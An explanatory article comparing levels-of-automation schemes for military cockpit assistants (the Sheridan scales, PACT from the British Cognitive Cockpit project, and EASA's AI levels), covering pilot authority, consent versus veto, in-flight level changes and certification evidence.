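# Levels of autonomy for cockpit assistants: PACT, the Sheridan scales and the EASA AI levels compared

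## What a level of autonomy describes, and what certification needs from it

When a missile battery's radar detects a combat aircraft, the aircraft's software assistant starts several defensive tasks at once. It offers to jam the radar and waits for the pilot to accept. It prompts the pilot to fly a turn. It also releases chaff, metallised strips that confuse radar, unless the pilot stops it. If a missile is on its way, the assistant fires flares without requesting approval.

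*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes an attack of this kind, which British researchers used to demonstrate such an assistant. A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide decisions and actions. Many writers use "level of autonomy" to mean much the same thing. The assistant in the attack works at four levels in the same few seconds, so a single level would be a poor description of the assistant, and a worse one of the whole aircraft.

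Three families of scales are relevant to cockpit assistants. The American engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues published ten-step scales in 1978 and 2000. PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) came out of British fighter research around 2000. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing levels for artificial intelligence in civil aviation since 2020. All three rest on a few ideas that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

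### Doing a thing and having authority over it

A task is a bounded piece of work that can have its own level of autonomy, such as releasing chaff or working out a new route. If a designer treats "self-defence" as one task, jamming and chaff release must share a level, whereas splitting it into two tasks lets the pilot delegate chaff release to the assistant and keep control of the jammer.

Authority is the right to decide on an action, permit it, stop it or override it. Someone can have authority over an action without carrying it out, though people easily confuse the two. On an airline flight, for example, the first officer may fly the aircraft from take-off to landing while the captain never touches the controls. The captain is still in command throughout and can take over by saying "I have control". The captain also keeps this authority when an autopilot does the flying.

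Taylor and colleagues report that this separation was essential in their project. The pilot had to keep authority over critical functions while the computer performed tasks on the pilot's behalf. They had in mind an earlier idea, considered by researchers from the late 1980s, for a "safety net" that would take over from a fighter pilot who had blacked out under high acceleration or lost all sense of which way was up. Operators cautiously welcomed the idea but had doubts about how reliable the monitoring would be, and the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".

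Responsibility, by contrast, is the duty to see that something goes properly and to answer for it if it does not. Taylor and colleagues write of delegating "responsibility" for the performance of tasks to the computer, but they can only mean performing the tasks, since a computer cannot be held to account. The pilot, the commanders, the designers and whoever approved the design still answer for the outcome. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, likewise treats ability, authority, responsibility and accountability as separate concepts whose relations need to be worked out. One clear relation is that a pilot can hardly answer for an action they had neither the right nor the time to stop.

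Consent and veto both fall between fully manual and fully automatic control, but they differ in what happens when the pilot doesn't respond. Under consent, the machine acts only if the pilot approves, whereas under veto it acts unless the pilot stops it. If jamming requires consent and chaff is subject to veto, a pilot who is too busy to respond during an attack will get chaff but no jamming. Veto may be sensible for a quick defensive measure, but it looks much less attractive for an irreversible action.

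A veto is also useful only if the pilot has enough time and information to use it. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a British government article published in August 2019 after two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, argues that automation has become so fundamental to flying an aircraft that a person in the cockpit cannot always override it. If so, a pilot may be unable to use authority that they have on paper. A level of automation describes how authority is meant to be divided between pilot and machine, so someone still has to check that the real machine works that way.

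### From dividing the work to sharing it

Human factors researchers call the division of tasks between people and machines function allocation. They usually trace it to a report on air navigation and traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951. The report contains eleven statements comparing people with machines, now known as Fitts's list. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once.

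Fitts and his co-authors qualified their list. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would one day build, and they recognised that cost, training and maintaining human skills might also matter. Read literally, without these qualifications, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person.

Even an accurate list would leave the designer of a combat assistant with two problems. First, the rule assigns each function entirely to the pilot or the computer, but some parts of jamming a radar suit the pilot and others suit the computer. A computer can detect the radar and propose jamming it faster than any pilot, but the pilot may have reasons for staying silent that the computer doesn't have. Second, the rule fixes the assignment once, during design. A pilot who is the better judge of a threat at one moment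 may be busy with a failed chaff system the next, as in the scenario that Taylor and colleagues describe.

Intermediate levels address the first difficulty by replacing the choice between person and machine with a series of steps, in which the machine might offer options, recommend one, act on approval or act subject to a veto. The scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 is the best-known early version. Fitts's comparison is still used in such scales as a reason for choosing one step over another. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) also start from it in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Army, but they want automation to draw on the differences between people and machines dynamically. This concerns the second difficulty, which a scale can address only if something can move a task from one step to another.

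### Changing the level in flight

Vogl and colleagues distinguish static, adaptable and adaptive automation. In static automation, the division of work stays as the designers fixed it. Their example is an autopilot, which the pilot can switch on or off but which does not adjust itself to a busy or confused pilot. In adaptable automation, the person changes the level to suit the situation. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level when some condition is met. The distinction between static and adaptable automation is small, since a pilot also changes the level by switching on an autopilot, but adaptable automation adds settings between on and off.

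Adaptable automation leaves the pilot in charge of dividing the work, but it adds a task when the pilot is already overloaded, which is when the change matters most. Adaptive automation removes that task but needs some measure of when to act. Vogl and colleagues list heart and brain activity, eye movements, task performance, the type of mission and the phase of flight as candidates. A wrong reading of any of these will change the level at the wrong time.

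The words "adaptable" and "adaptive" describe who or what changes the level of autonomy, not who has authority over the change. In the arrangement Taylor and colleagues propose, the pilot agrees before take-off on the rules by which the system may later change levels by itself. The system is adaptive, but the pilot exercises authority over the changes by agreeing on the rules. It is debatable whether that agreement still counts as permission an hour later, in circumstances the pilot did not foresee, but it is at least more definite than the permission pilots give most automation.

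Such a change contributed to a crash in 1994. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* describes how the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his children sit on the flight deck, where one of them pushed against the autopilot's control inputs for 30 seconds. This made the flight computer switch the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, to manual control, while the autopilot kept the other controls. A warning light came on without a sound, and the pilots missed it. The autopilot tried to compensate by raising the nose and adding thrust, and the aircraft began to stall. It eventually crashed into a mountain range, killing everyone on board. The article puts much of the blame on the crew's difficulty in understanding what the automation was doing.

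In terms of levels, a human had one control task on the A310 and the machine had others. This division had changed in flight without anyone on the flight deck intending it. Dividing the controls was not itself the mistake. The same article reports that some pilots would like to switch off part of their automation and keep the rest, but the system only lets them switch off all of it or none.

A scheme for describing a combat assistant therefore has to pass three tests:

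1. Can it give different tasks different levels at the same moment?
2. Can it express a change of level in flight?
3. Can it specify who or what may trigger a change, and which changes it bars?

The last of these is the most demanding because it concerns a whole set of possible changes and the conditions on them. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) built a framework that classifies the triggers of adaptive systems, including those that end an adaptation as well as those that begin one. A rule that gives the assistant control of the flares when the pilot is overloaded is incomplete unless it also specifies how the pilot gets control back.

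An example from Taylor and colleagues gives an idea of what a full answer looks like. The assistant normally releases chaff automatically. If less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the task may drop to release subject to the pilot's veto, to advice alone, or to full manual control. It may not drop to release with the pilot's consent, or to advice given only on request. Taylor and colleagues give no reason for these two exclusions, and a squadron might choose others. But the pilot and anyone who has to check the system can know before the flight which levels the task may move to.

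Some evidence suggests that the choice of trigger affects how people work with a machine. *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies published between 2000 and 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when the person's state or an outside event triggered the change, when the person could see why it happened, and when they could override it quickly. Switching based on performance could erode trust and narrow people's attention if it was opaque or badly timed. These studies come from industrial settings, where operators rarely face threats as immediate as an incoming missile, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a cockpit, though the warning about opaque switching fits the A310 fairly well.

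### What an approving authority needs

In certification, an authority accepts evidence that a defined design meets defined requirements. The authority approves a particular configuration for particular uses, and must reconsider its approval if either changes significantly. Civil airliners need approval from bodies such as EASA or the US Federal Aviation Administration. Military aircraft generally need approval from military authorities, which borrow from civil practice but are not bound by civil rules.

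*The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* divides the regulator's job into two parts. The regulator has to understand the technical complexity of the automation, and then assure that the aircraft is safe to operate in every flight profile and that people can operate it safely. Automation might fully meet its specification and still leave the crew unsure what it is doing.

No authority could examine every part of an aircraft with the same thoroughness, so the level of scrutiny depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Engineers assess what would happen if each function stopped working, or worked when it should not. In civil aviation, they sort these effects into five classes, from no effect on safety to catastrophic. The class sets the assurance level, which is how rigorously the system or item must be developed and checked. For software, the standard DO-178C (ED-12C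 in Europe) has levels from E, which carries no requirements, to A. Developers of Level A software must trace requirements to code and code back to requirements, and show by testing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. People independent of the developers must verify much of the work.

A system's assurance level depends on how serious its failure would be, not on how much it automates. A fly-by-wire computer that only passes on the pilot's commands needs the highest assurance, because its failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. A sophisticated route planner may need much less if the pilot has time to check its suggestions.

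The level of automation affects how severe a failure is. Suppose an assistant wrongly works out an evasive turn towards a hillside. An alert pilot may see the hill and refuse if the assistant can only advise, but the same error may kill the pilot if the assistant can fly the turn itself. Where the level can change in flight, the cautious course is to develop the software for the most dangerous level it can reach. Preventing the assistant from turning the aircraft automatically might reduce the burden, but the certification authority will want good evidence that the restriction works.

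Flexible levels also increase the number of combinations to check. Five tasks with six possible levels each give 6⁵, or 7,776, combinations. Allowing only four levels per task, as in the chaff example, reduces this to 4⁵, or 1,024. Many of these combinations will be harmless or equivalent, and engineers would not test them one by one. But someone may have to produce evidence for each permitted change, which is a practical reason to bar changes that no pilot needs.

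Learned software makes the evidence harder to produce. In conventional code, a reviewer can point to the lines that stop the assistant from releasing flares on the ground. Developers of a neural network choose its structure, training data and training procedure, but its behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights, and nobody wrote any of them to meet a particular requirement. Some familiar checks are also less informative. Running every line of a conventional program at least exercises all its instructions, whereas a single input to a simple network may run every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input. Software that keeps learning in service may also cease to be the design that the authority approved. The assistant in the British research avoided much of this difficulty because its tactical advice came from knowledge-based software, which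 encodes what human experts know. A present-day successor might well use learned components for the same job.

Whether a scheme leads to certification evidence is a separate question from the three tests. A scheme could describe every shift of authority in the missile attack and still give an approving authority nothing to examine. Calling the turn "advisory" helps if an engineer can derive a requirement from the word, such as "the assistant shall not move the flight controls", work out what happens if the assistant breaks it, and design a test that would catch the fault.

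## The Sheridan scales, 1978 to 2000

The first ten-level scale came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person and a computer might jointly control an undersea vehicle and its mechanical arms. They wrote their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under a US Navy contract. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance.

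In the 1970s, divers were close to the greatest depths at which they could work, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible could go deeper, but its pressure hull and life support made it expensive. A remotely controlled vehicle avoided these problems, but it gave its operator a poor view, little sense of touch and, if it had no cable, a slow connection. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1.5 kilometres per second in water. An operator whose vehicle is three kilometres away waits about four seconds to see the effect of each command.

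Nobody can steer a mechanical arm smoothly with a four-second delay, so the MIT group favoured supervisory control, in which the operator gives a computer a short program or a goal, watches the result and takes over when necessary. The computer has to decide some things for itself, but only for short periods and under restricted conditions. Supervisory control suits the cockpit for a similar reason. A combat pilot has no such delay, but can spare only a few seconds of attention for any one task during an attack.

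SUPERMAN, an experimental system at MIT, illustrates what the operator handed over to the computer. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the remote arm to the nut and programmed the rest with buttons. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back, let go and repeated the cycle. Otherwise the nut was free and the computer returned control to the operator, who could store the program and run it again by pressing one button.

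### What the ten levels of 1978 describe

Suppose an undersea vehicle has to grip a damaged pipe. The 1978 scale offers ten ways to divide the choice of where to grip it:

1. The operator finds the possible grips, chooses one and turns it over to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer finds the possible grips, and the operator chooses.
3. The computer also suggests one, but the operator need not follow the suggestion.
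4. The computer selects a grip, and the operator may or may not use it.
5. The computer selects a grip and carries it out if the operator approves.
6. The computer selects a grip and tells the operator in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the operator what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the operator only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the operator only if it decides that the operator should know.
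10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does the job, whether to tell the operator.

Beside these descriptions, Sheridan and Verplank listed the functions that the human and the computer perform at each level, such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. A level therefore covers a whole sequence, from the search for options to the report afterwards, but only for a single elementary decision. A sizeable job contains many such decisions.

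The nut program can correctly be rated at different levels, depending on which decision the analyst picks. The operator decides to remove the nut, chooses the program and starts it, which is level 1 because the computer only implements the operator's choice. After every pull, the computer decides without asking anyone whether to turn the nut again. That smaller decision belongs somewhere between levels 7 and 9, depending on what the computer tells the operator about it. Calling a combat assistant "level 5 for evasion" likewise leaves open whether the pilot approves the decision to evade, the direction of the turn or each movement of the controls.

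Levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart. The most likely reading is that the operator can still choose from the full set of options at level 3, but can only accept or reject the computer's selection at level 4.

Between levels 5 and 6, the operator's role changes from consenting to an action to vetoing it, so from level 6 upwards the assistant acts even if the operator does not respond. For a busy operator this is by far the largest step on the scale, although the numbering makes it look like any other. The numbers only rank the levels, so an assistant at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4 in any useful sense.

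Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns after the computer acts. This can matter a good deal to a pilot, who might plan a route through a defended area without knowing that half the chaff has gone. But the computer releases chaff in the same circumstances at all three levels, so the distinctions give little help to someone who mainly wants to know what the computer may do without permission. At level 10, the computer also decides whether the job needs doing.

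The list omits some arrangements. One is a computer that announces an action just before performing it, leaving no time for a veto, which is roughly how an assistant might release flares when a missile is close. Researchers later added this case as "level 6.5". Another is a computer that blocks what a person is trying to do, as the flight control computers of modern Airbus airliners normally do when a pilot tries to raise the nose too far. Level 7 does not specify whether the person can stop an action once it has begun.

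### Four functions in place of one

The 1978 scale gives one number to the whole sequence. A machine can automate the gathering of data almost completely and still leave the decision to a person, and a single number does not show this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the sequence into four functions and let designers automate each to a different degree:

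- Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. At a low level, a machine might point a sensor where it is likely to be useful. At a high level, it filters the data and shows the operator only part of them.
- Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data. A simple form predicts where an aircraft will be in a minute's time, and a more advanced one combines several measurements into a single value.
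- Decision selection is choosing among possible actions.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice. A photocopier that sorts and staples the pages automates more of this function than one that leaves a loose pile.

The four functions follow a simplified account of how people process information, in which sensing leads to perception, then decision, then response. Parasuraman and colleagues knew that real thinking is less orderly, but they wanted categories that a designer could use. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" of automation to mean the part of human information processing that the machine supports, and treats the level of automation separately.

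The 2000 model has its own list of ten levels, but these mainly describe decision selection. For acquisition and analysis, Parasuraman and colleagues offer a continuum from low to high, with examples. A designer therefore has no numbered level for specifying how far a threat display filters its data.

The functions are also not fully independent, because from level 5 upwards the decision scale includes the computer executing the action. A profile with decision selection at level 7 and entirely manual implementation would therefore be contradictory.

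### Choosing a level

Parasuraman and colleagues intend the model for design as well as description, and present it as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Designers first choose which functions to automate and propose a level for each. They then assess each level's effect on the person against four primary criteria: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right) and loss of skill. If the effect is bad, they change the level and assess it again. They may then make another change after considering secondary criteria, including the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision.

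For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues supported a high degree of automation in gathering and analysing information, provided that the automation was reliable. For decisions, they favoured high levels only where the risk was low. Researchers who later applied the 2000 model to the US Army's planned robotic vehicles similarly advised automating decisions only to a moderate level unless 100 per cent reliability could be assured, a condition no combat assistant will meet. But Parasuraman and colleagues also accepted high automation of decisions in emergencies that leave a person too little time to act, as a missile attack often does.

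The criteria can support opposite conclusions about the same task. For example, releasing chaff automatically saves the pilot work, but the pilot may lose track of how much is left. The model contains no formula for weighing one effect against the other. "Objective basis" therefore overstates how objective the criteria are, though a designer who uses them at least has to write down the reasons for choosing a level.

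Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that designers need not fix the level in advance and that it could vary during operation with the demands of the situation. They pointed to existing research on adaptive automation but did not add a notation for such changes to their scale.

### The two lists compared

Much of the wording of the 2000 scale had already appeared in Sheridan's 1992 book on telerobotics. Levels 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 mean nearly the same in both versions. The other levels kept their numbers but changed more in meaning.

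| Level | 1978 scale | 2000 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides, then hands the job to the computer to implement | The computer offers no assistance, and the human takes all decisions and actions |
| 3 | The computer finds options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not do | The computer suggests one option |
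| 6 | The computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action | The computer allows the human a restricted time to veto |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human |

Level 1 of the 1978 scale allows the computer to do much of the physical work. A fly-by-wire aircraft fits it well, since the pilot chooses a movement and the computers move the control surfaces. The same aircraft does not fit level 1 of the 2000 scale, because the pilot has assistance. The 2000 model corrects for this by recording implementation separately, but the correction is lost when the list of ten levels is used without the rest of the model.

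An assistant that suggests one evasive turn but lets the pilot choose another is at level 3 on the 1978 scale and level 4 on the 2000 scale. If a requirement for "level 3" doesn't name the scale, two contractors could build different displays.

The change at level 6 is more serious, because the time the person has to intervene went from plenty in 1978 to restricted in 2000. An assistant that gives the pilot two seconds to stop a chaff release fits the later wording, but two seconds could hardly be called plenty. Neither version sets a minimum, so a designer would have to find one by measuring how quickly pilots notice, understand and respond to a message while busy with something else.

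### A collision alert as a four-part profile

Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and calculates how soon each will come closest. If another aircraft comes too near, TCAS issues a traffic alert. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot then flies the manoeuvre.

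The crew can also set TCAS to give traffic alerts only, for instance after an engine failure, when the aircraft may be unable to climb as instructed. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory by itself. The 2000 model gives each of these arrangements its own profile:

| Function | Pilot flies the advisory | Traffic alerts only | Autopilot flies the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High | High | High |
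| Information analysis | High | High | High |
| Decision selection | Level 4 | Level 1 | About level 7 |
| Action implementation | Low | Low | High |

In the profiles, all three arrangements rely on the same sensing and much the same calculation, so the first two rows need the same care from a designer in every column. The arrangements differ in who chooses the manoeuvre and who flies it.

Some of the entries are only approximate. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs, but the autopilot starts the manoeuvre as the crew hears about it. The pilot can also disconnect the autopilot partway through, which is not part of the level 7 description. Even the "level 4" in the first column is a little misleading. At that level the computer suggests an option, but airline pilots must normally follow a resolution advisory even when an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. This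 obligation comes from operating rules and cannot be deduced from the level.

More importantly for a combat assistant, the columns don't show what triggers TCAS to change from one arrangement to another, how long the change lasts or which changes are permitted. A pilot needs to know all three. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS automatically stops giving resolution advisories until the aircraft climbs. A crew can put it in the same column by choosing the traffic-alerts-only setting, and it stays there until someone changes the setting. In the terms used earlier, the first change is adaptive and the second is adaptable. No crew can restore the advisories near the ground, which amounts to a barred change.

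### The three tests

The first test is whether a scheme can give different tasks different levels at the same moment. Sheridan and Verplank tied each level to one elementary decision, so nothing prevents an analyst from giving jamming one level and chaff another. The 2000 model explicitly allows different degrees of automation within one system, but it divides the system by function, and a combat assistant also needs divisions by task. An analyst can combine the two by setting a level for each function within each task, which would take 20 entries for five defensive tasks. Neither publication explains how to divide a mission into tasks or how finely to do it. The scales pass the first test if the analyst makes those decisions.

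The scales do less well at describing changes in flight. The 2000 paper recognises that levels may vary, but each level and each profile still describes one arrangement. An analyst can describe the arrangements before and after a change, as with TCAS, without describing the transition between them. SUPERMAN's designers had found that this transition could be awkward. An operator could take over by pulling on the control stick, but by then the stick and the remote arm might be in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before handing over control. A pilot who takes over during an automatic turn may have a similar problem, with the controls in an unexpected position and the aircraft already banking.

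Neither scale passes the third test, because neither specifies who or what may trigger a change of level, or which changes are prohibited. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act, but it does not decide its own level. Sheridan later treated these as separate matters. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) set out to sharpen the distinctions between the concepts in the title, which include level of automation and allocation authority, the right to decide who does what.

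An analyst can attach rules to the levels, such as "decision selection falls from level 4 to level 1 below 1,000 feet and returns above it". This is a good specification that an engineer could test, but the scale defines only what the two levels mean. Everything else that makes the rule testable comes from the analyst. Another analyst might omit the return condition, and a reviewer could not use the scale to show that the specification was incomplete.

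### What Sheridan intended

*Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, explains that he and Verplank proposed levels in 1978 to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. It acknowledges the criticism that the scale gave no guidance on system design, and replies that they never intended the original report to give any. It adds that a classification by levels can take many forms.

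This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale. It works less well for the 2000 model, which Sheridan co-authored and which is explicitly meant to help designers choose levels. Even there, the help comes from the criteria that a designer uses to choose among the ten levels.

He repeated the warning in 2018, after road vehicle regulators had adopted levels of their own. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the use of levels for automated cars, quote him as saying that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He cited the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context. Unlike some other critics, Sheridan did not attack the whole idea of levels.

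His objection to Level 3 of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) driving scale is more useful to the designer of a combat assistant. At this level, a car drives itself under limited conditions and may ask the driver to take over. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018), Sheridan and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki examined this definition and ways to improve it. In the basic version of Level 3, the system disengages a suitable time after its request. Inagaki has asked whether that is sensible, since the driver may not have responded. The designer of a combat assistant that hands a task back to an overloaded pilot has to answer the same question, and neither of Sheridan's scales provides a place to record the answer.

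## PACT and the Cognitive Cockpit, 1980s to 2002

Sheridan's scales left the analyst to decide who could change a level and when. Engineers building assistants for combat pilots had to settle both questions, because they expected levels to change in flight while the pilot was busy. The US Air Force began work on one such assistant, Pilot's Associate, in the early 1980s. It was a group of cooperating programs that shared information about the mission, the outside world, the aircraft and the pilot's condition. The programs used this information to plan, suggest courses of action and rearrange the cockpit displays.

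The programme's rule was that the pilot is in charge. This was hard to implement, because an associate that asked permission for everything would burden the pilot with questions. The designers therefore defined seven operational relationships, which described how the pilot and the associate could share a task. Pilots could also select modes that changed how much the associate did for them.

Pilots, however, tended to see only three kinds of help rather than seven: automation that acts by itself, automation that asks first and automation that only advises. Software engineers need finer distinctions, but a distinction that pilots don't notice cannot help them predict what the aircraft will do. The pilots' three categories leave out veto. This is dangerous because a pilot who mistakes a veto arrangement for an ask-first one will wait for a question while the assistant goes ahead.

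The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, intended for a future attack and scout helicopter. In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, Christopher Miller describes the Cockpit Information Manager, the part of the system that the crew dealt with. It estimated the crew's intentions, chose display pages, removed clutter from the symbols, panned and zoomed the map, and allocated tasks. Miller also worked on the British project that produced PACT, and that project drew on the lessons of the Army programme.

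### The modules of the Cognitive Cockpit

The Cognitive Cockpit, or "cogpit", came out of research for the UK Ministry of Defence in the late 1990s (Aviation Today, 2005). It was a test bed for decision support in single-seat fast jets, whose pilots have no second crew member to share the work. The project belonged to the government's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), whose researchers wanted pilots to delegate to the automation much as they would to a skilled colleague. A pilot might state a goal, part of a plan or a constraint, and leave the automation to carry out the task.

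Taylor and colleagues list eight jobs for a cockpit assistant. It monitors the pilot, the environment and the mission plan. It works out a new plan when something unexpected happens, keeps the plan up to date and configures the displays and controls. It also decides which tasks to automate and carries them out. Listing the decision to automate as a separate job is useful because neither of Sheridan's scales distinguishes choosing a level from acting at it.

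Taylor, Bonner and colleagues (2000), in *Cognitive cockpit engineering*, described the Cognitive Cockpit project as a coupling of functional state assessment, task knowledge management and decision support. These correspond roughly to the project's three modules.

The Situation Assessment Support System monitors the aircraft and its surroundings and recommends actions. It compares data such as heading, altitude and known threats with a large store of tactical knowledge. This knowledge covers four areas: mission progress, the health of the aircraft's systems, the attack on the target, and the use of defensive aids or re-routing to deal with threats and weather. Taylor and colleagues report that support for defensive aids and re-routing worked in a demonstration. The team still needed experts' knowledge of what to do when a pilot was disoriented or unconscious.

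The Cognition Monitor uses four classes of data to estimate the pilot's alertness, stress, intentions and several kinds of workload. Physiological measurements include breathing, skin temperature and the electrical activity of the brain and heart. Behavioural measurements include where the pilot is looking and how the pilot uses the controls. The monitor also uses the pilot's own ratings of workload on particular tasks, and contextual data such as altitude, acceleration and the current threat.

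Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot studying a digital map while the aircraft accelerates nose-down. The balance organs of the inner ear can produce a false sensation of level flight under these conditions. Aircraft data show the dive, the pilot's use of the map suggests that nobody is looking outside, and brain recordings may show that the pilot is absorbed in a visual task. No single measurement would be enough, but together they suggest that the pilot is unlikely to notice the dive.

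The Tasking Interface Manager combines the output of the other two modules with its own record of the mission's goals and tasks. It checks for discrepancies, such as a planned climb that has not begun, and manages how the cockpit presents information. It also uses PACT to manage the autonomy level of each task.

### Six levels from Commanded to Automatic

Michael Bonner and Robert Taylor gave their names to the PACT framework. For each level, Taylor and colleagues define what the computer may do, what authority the pilot has and what information the pilot receives:

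| Level | Computer's autonomy | Pilot's authority | Information shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT 0, Commanded | None | Full | None, because the pilot can see directly how the task is going |
| PACT 1, At Call | Advises only if the pilot asks | Full | Advice, only on request |
| PACT 2, Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice | Advice |
| PACT 3, In Support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action | Advice, feedback on the action, and alerts and warnings if an authorised action fails |
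| PACT 4, Direct Support | Advises an action and takes it unless the pilot revokes it | Revokes the action | Feedback on the action, and alerts and warnings if it fails |
| PACT 5, Automatic | Full | Interrupts | On or off, and failure warnings; performance only if required |

Suppose the task is to jam a radar. At PACT 0, the pilot notices the radar, decides to jam it and switches on the jammer. At PACT 1, if the pilot asks, the assistant recommends whether to jam. At PACT 2, it does so without being asked. The pilot still operates the jammer at both levels. At PACT 3, the assistant switches it on once the pilot authorises this. At PACT 4, the assistant announces that it will jam the radar and does so unless the pilot objects. At PACT 5, it simply jams the radar, though the pilot can interrupt.

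Taylor and colleagues also give each level an "operational relationship", a term that Pilot's Associate had used. At PACT 3 the computer backs up the pilot, and at PACT 4 the pilot backs up the computer. This reversal shows the change from consent to veto more clearly than the level numbers do. The pilot still has work to do at PACT 4, because backing up the computer means monitoring it.

Recording the information separately fixes a weakness of the 1978 scale, which used three of its ten levels to distinguish how much the computer reports after acting. But the information column for PACT 4 lists only feedback on the action and warnings of failure, and a pilot needs advance notice to veto an action. The word "advised" in the definition implies such notice, and the prototype announced a chaff release before making it, but a contractor working only from the information column could leave the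 announcement out.

### Why Bonner and Taylor cut the number of levels

PACT has three main modes: commanded, assisted and automatic. The assisted mode contains PACT 1 to PACT 4. Taylor and colleagues explain that they wanted only the necessary and sufficient levels, and that pilots had to be able to understand and control them easily. An analyst at a desk can manage ten levels without much trouble, but a pilot under attack has to remember what each level permits for several tasks at once. Adding a level that makes no practical difference increases the risk that the pilot will confuse one level with another.

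Most of the reduction comes from the top of the scale. PACT 5 roughly covers levels 7 to 9 on the 1978 scale. PACT has no counterpart to level 10 on the 2000 scale, where the computer ignores the human, because the pilot can interrupt a task even at PACT 5. Bonner and Taylor kept consent and veto as separate levels and included a level for advice on request, which neither ten-level scale has. That level is useful to a pilot who wants a quiet cockpit but may need help later.

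PACT still has six levels, while pilots tended to see only three kinds of automation in Pilot's Associate. PACT 5, PACT 3 and PACT 2 match those three kinds fairly well. PACT's three main modes don't, because the assisted mode includes automation that asks first, automation that only advises and automation that acts unless stopped. Telling a pilot that a task is "assisted" therefore doesn't make clear whether the assistant will act if the pilot stays silent.

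The names of the assisted levels come from the army, where terms such as "at call" and "direct support" describe how one unit supports another. Bonner and Taylor chose them to fit ideas that military users already had. Familiar terms save some learning, and these usefully suggest that the assistant, like a supporting unit, helps without taking command. But "In Support" and "Direct Support" sound like two degrees of the same thing, although the assistant needs the pilot's approval to act at the first level and acts at the second unless the pilot objects. A fast-jet pilot may also know army terms less well than a soldier does. Taylor and colleagues report no test of whether pilots remembered the difference between the two levels.

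### How a PACT contract works

Pilots are liable to lose confidence in a machine that does something they did not expect. Dudfield, who discussed DERA's cockpit research in FlightGlobal's *Increasing volumes of data means pilots must be helped to make decisions*, called such events "automation surprises". PACT tries to prevent them by having the pilot agree in advance on how far each task may be automated. Bonner and Taylor called the agreement a contract, a word that aircrews already used in cooperative air defence. It works as follows:

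1. The pilot and the system use the same model of the mission's tasks, so that an instruction about one of them means the same to both. The pilot can deal with tasks singly or in related groups.
2. Before the flight, the pilot agrees on a default level for each task, the other levels to which it may move and the circumstances that trigger a move. Taylor and colleagues advise choosing these to reduce the risk of failing at that particular task.
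3. During the flight, the Tasking Interface Manager follows each task from pending to active to completed. A display shows the current level and the permitted alternatives.
4. When the modules detect that a triggering circumstance has arisen, the manager changes the level and notifies the pilot.
5. The pilot can ask for the reason and can override the change.

Pilots can store their preferred contracts as defaults, which apply until they are changed. When planning a mission, they can choose different levels to suit it. They can also change a level in flight, which Taylor and colleagues expected them to do with buttons on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or spoken commands. The system can also change a level automatically, under rules the pilot has agreed to.

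PACT allows both adaptable changes, made by the pilot, and adaptive changes, made by a rule, to the same task, so the pilot and a rule can disagree. Suppose a rule lowers the level of a task because the aircraft is short of fuel, and the pilot raises it again. The rule might lower it again a second later because the aircraft is still short of fuel. The pilot's override has little effect unless the system retains it, and somebody has to decide for how long, which Taylor and colleagues don't specify.

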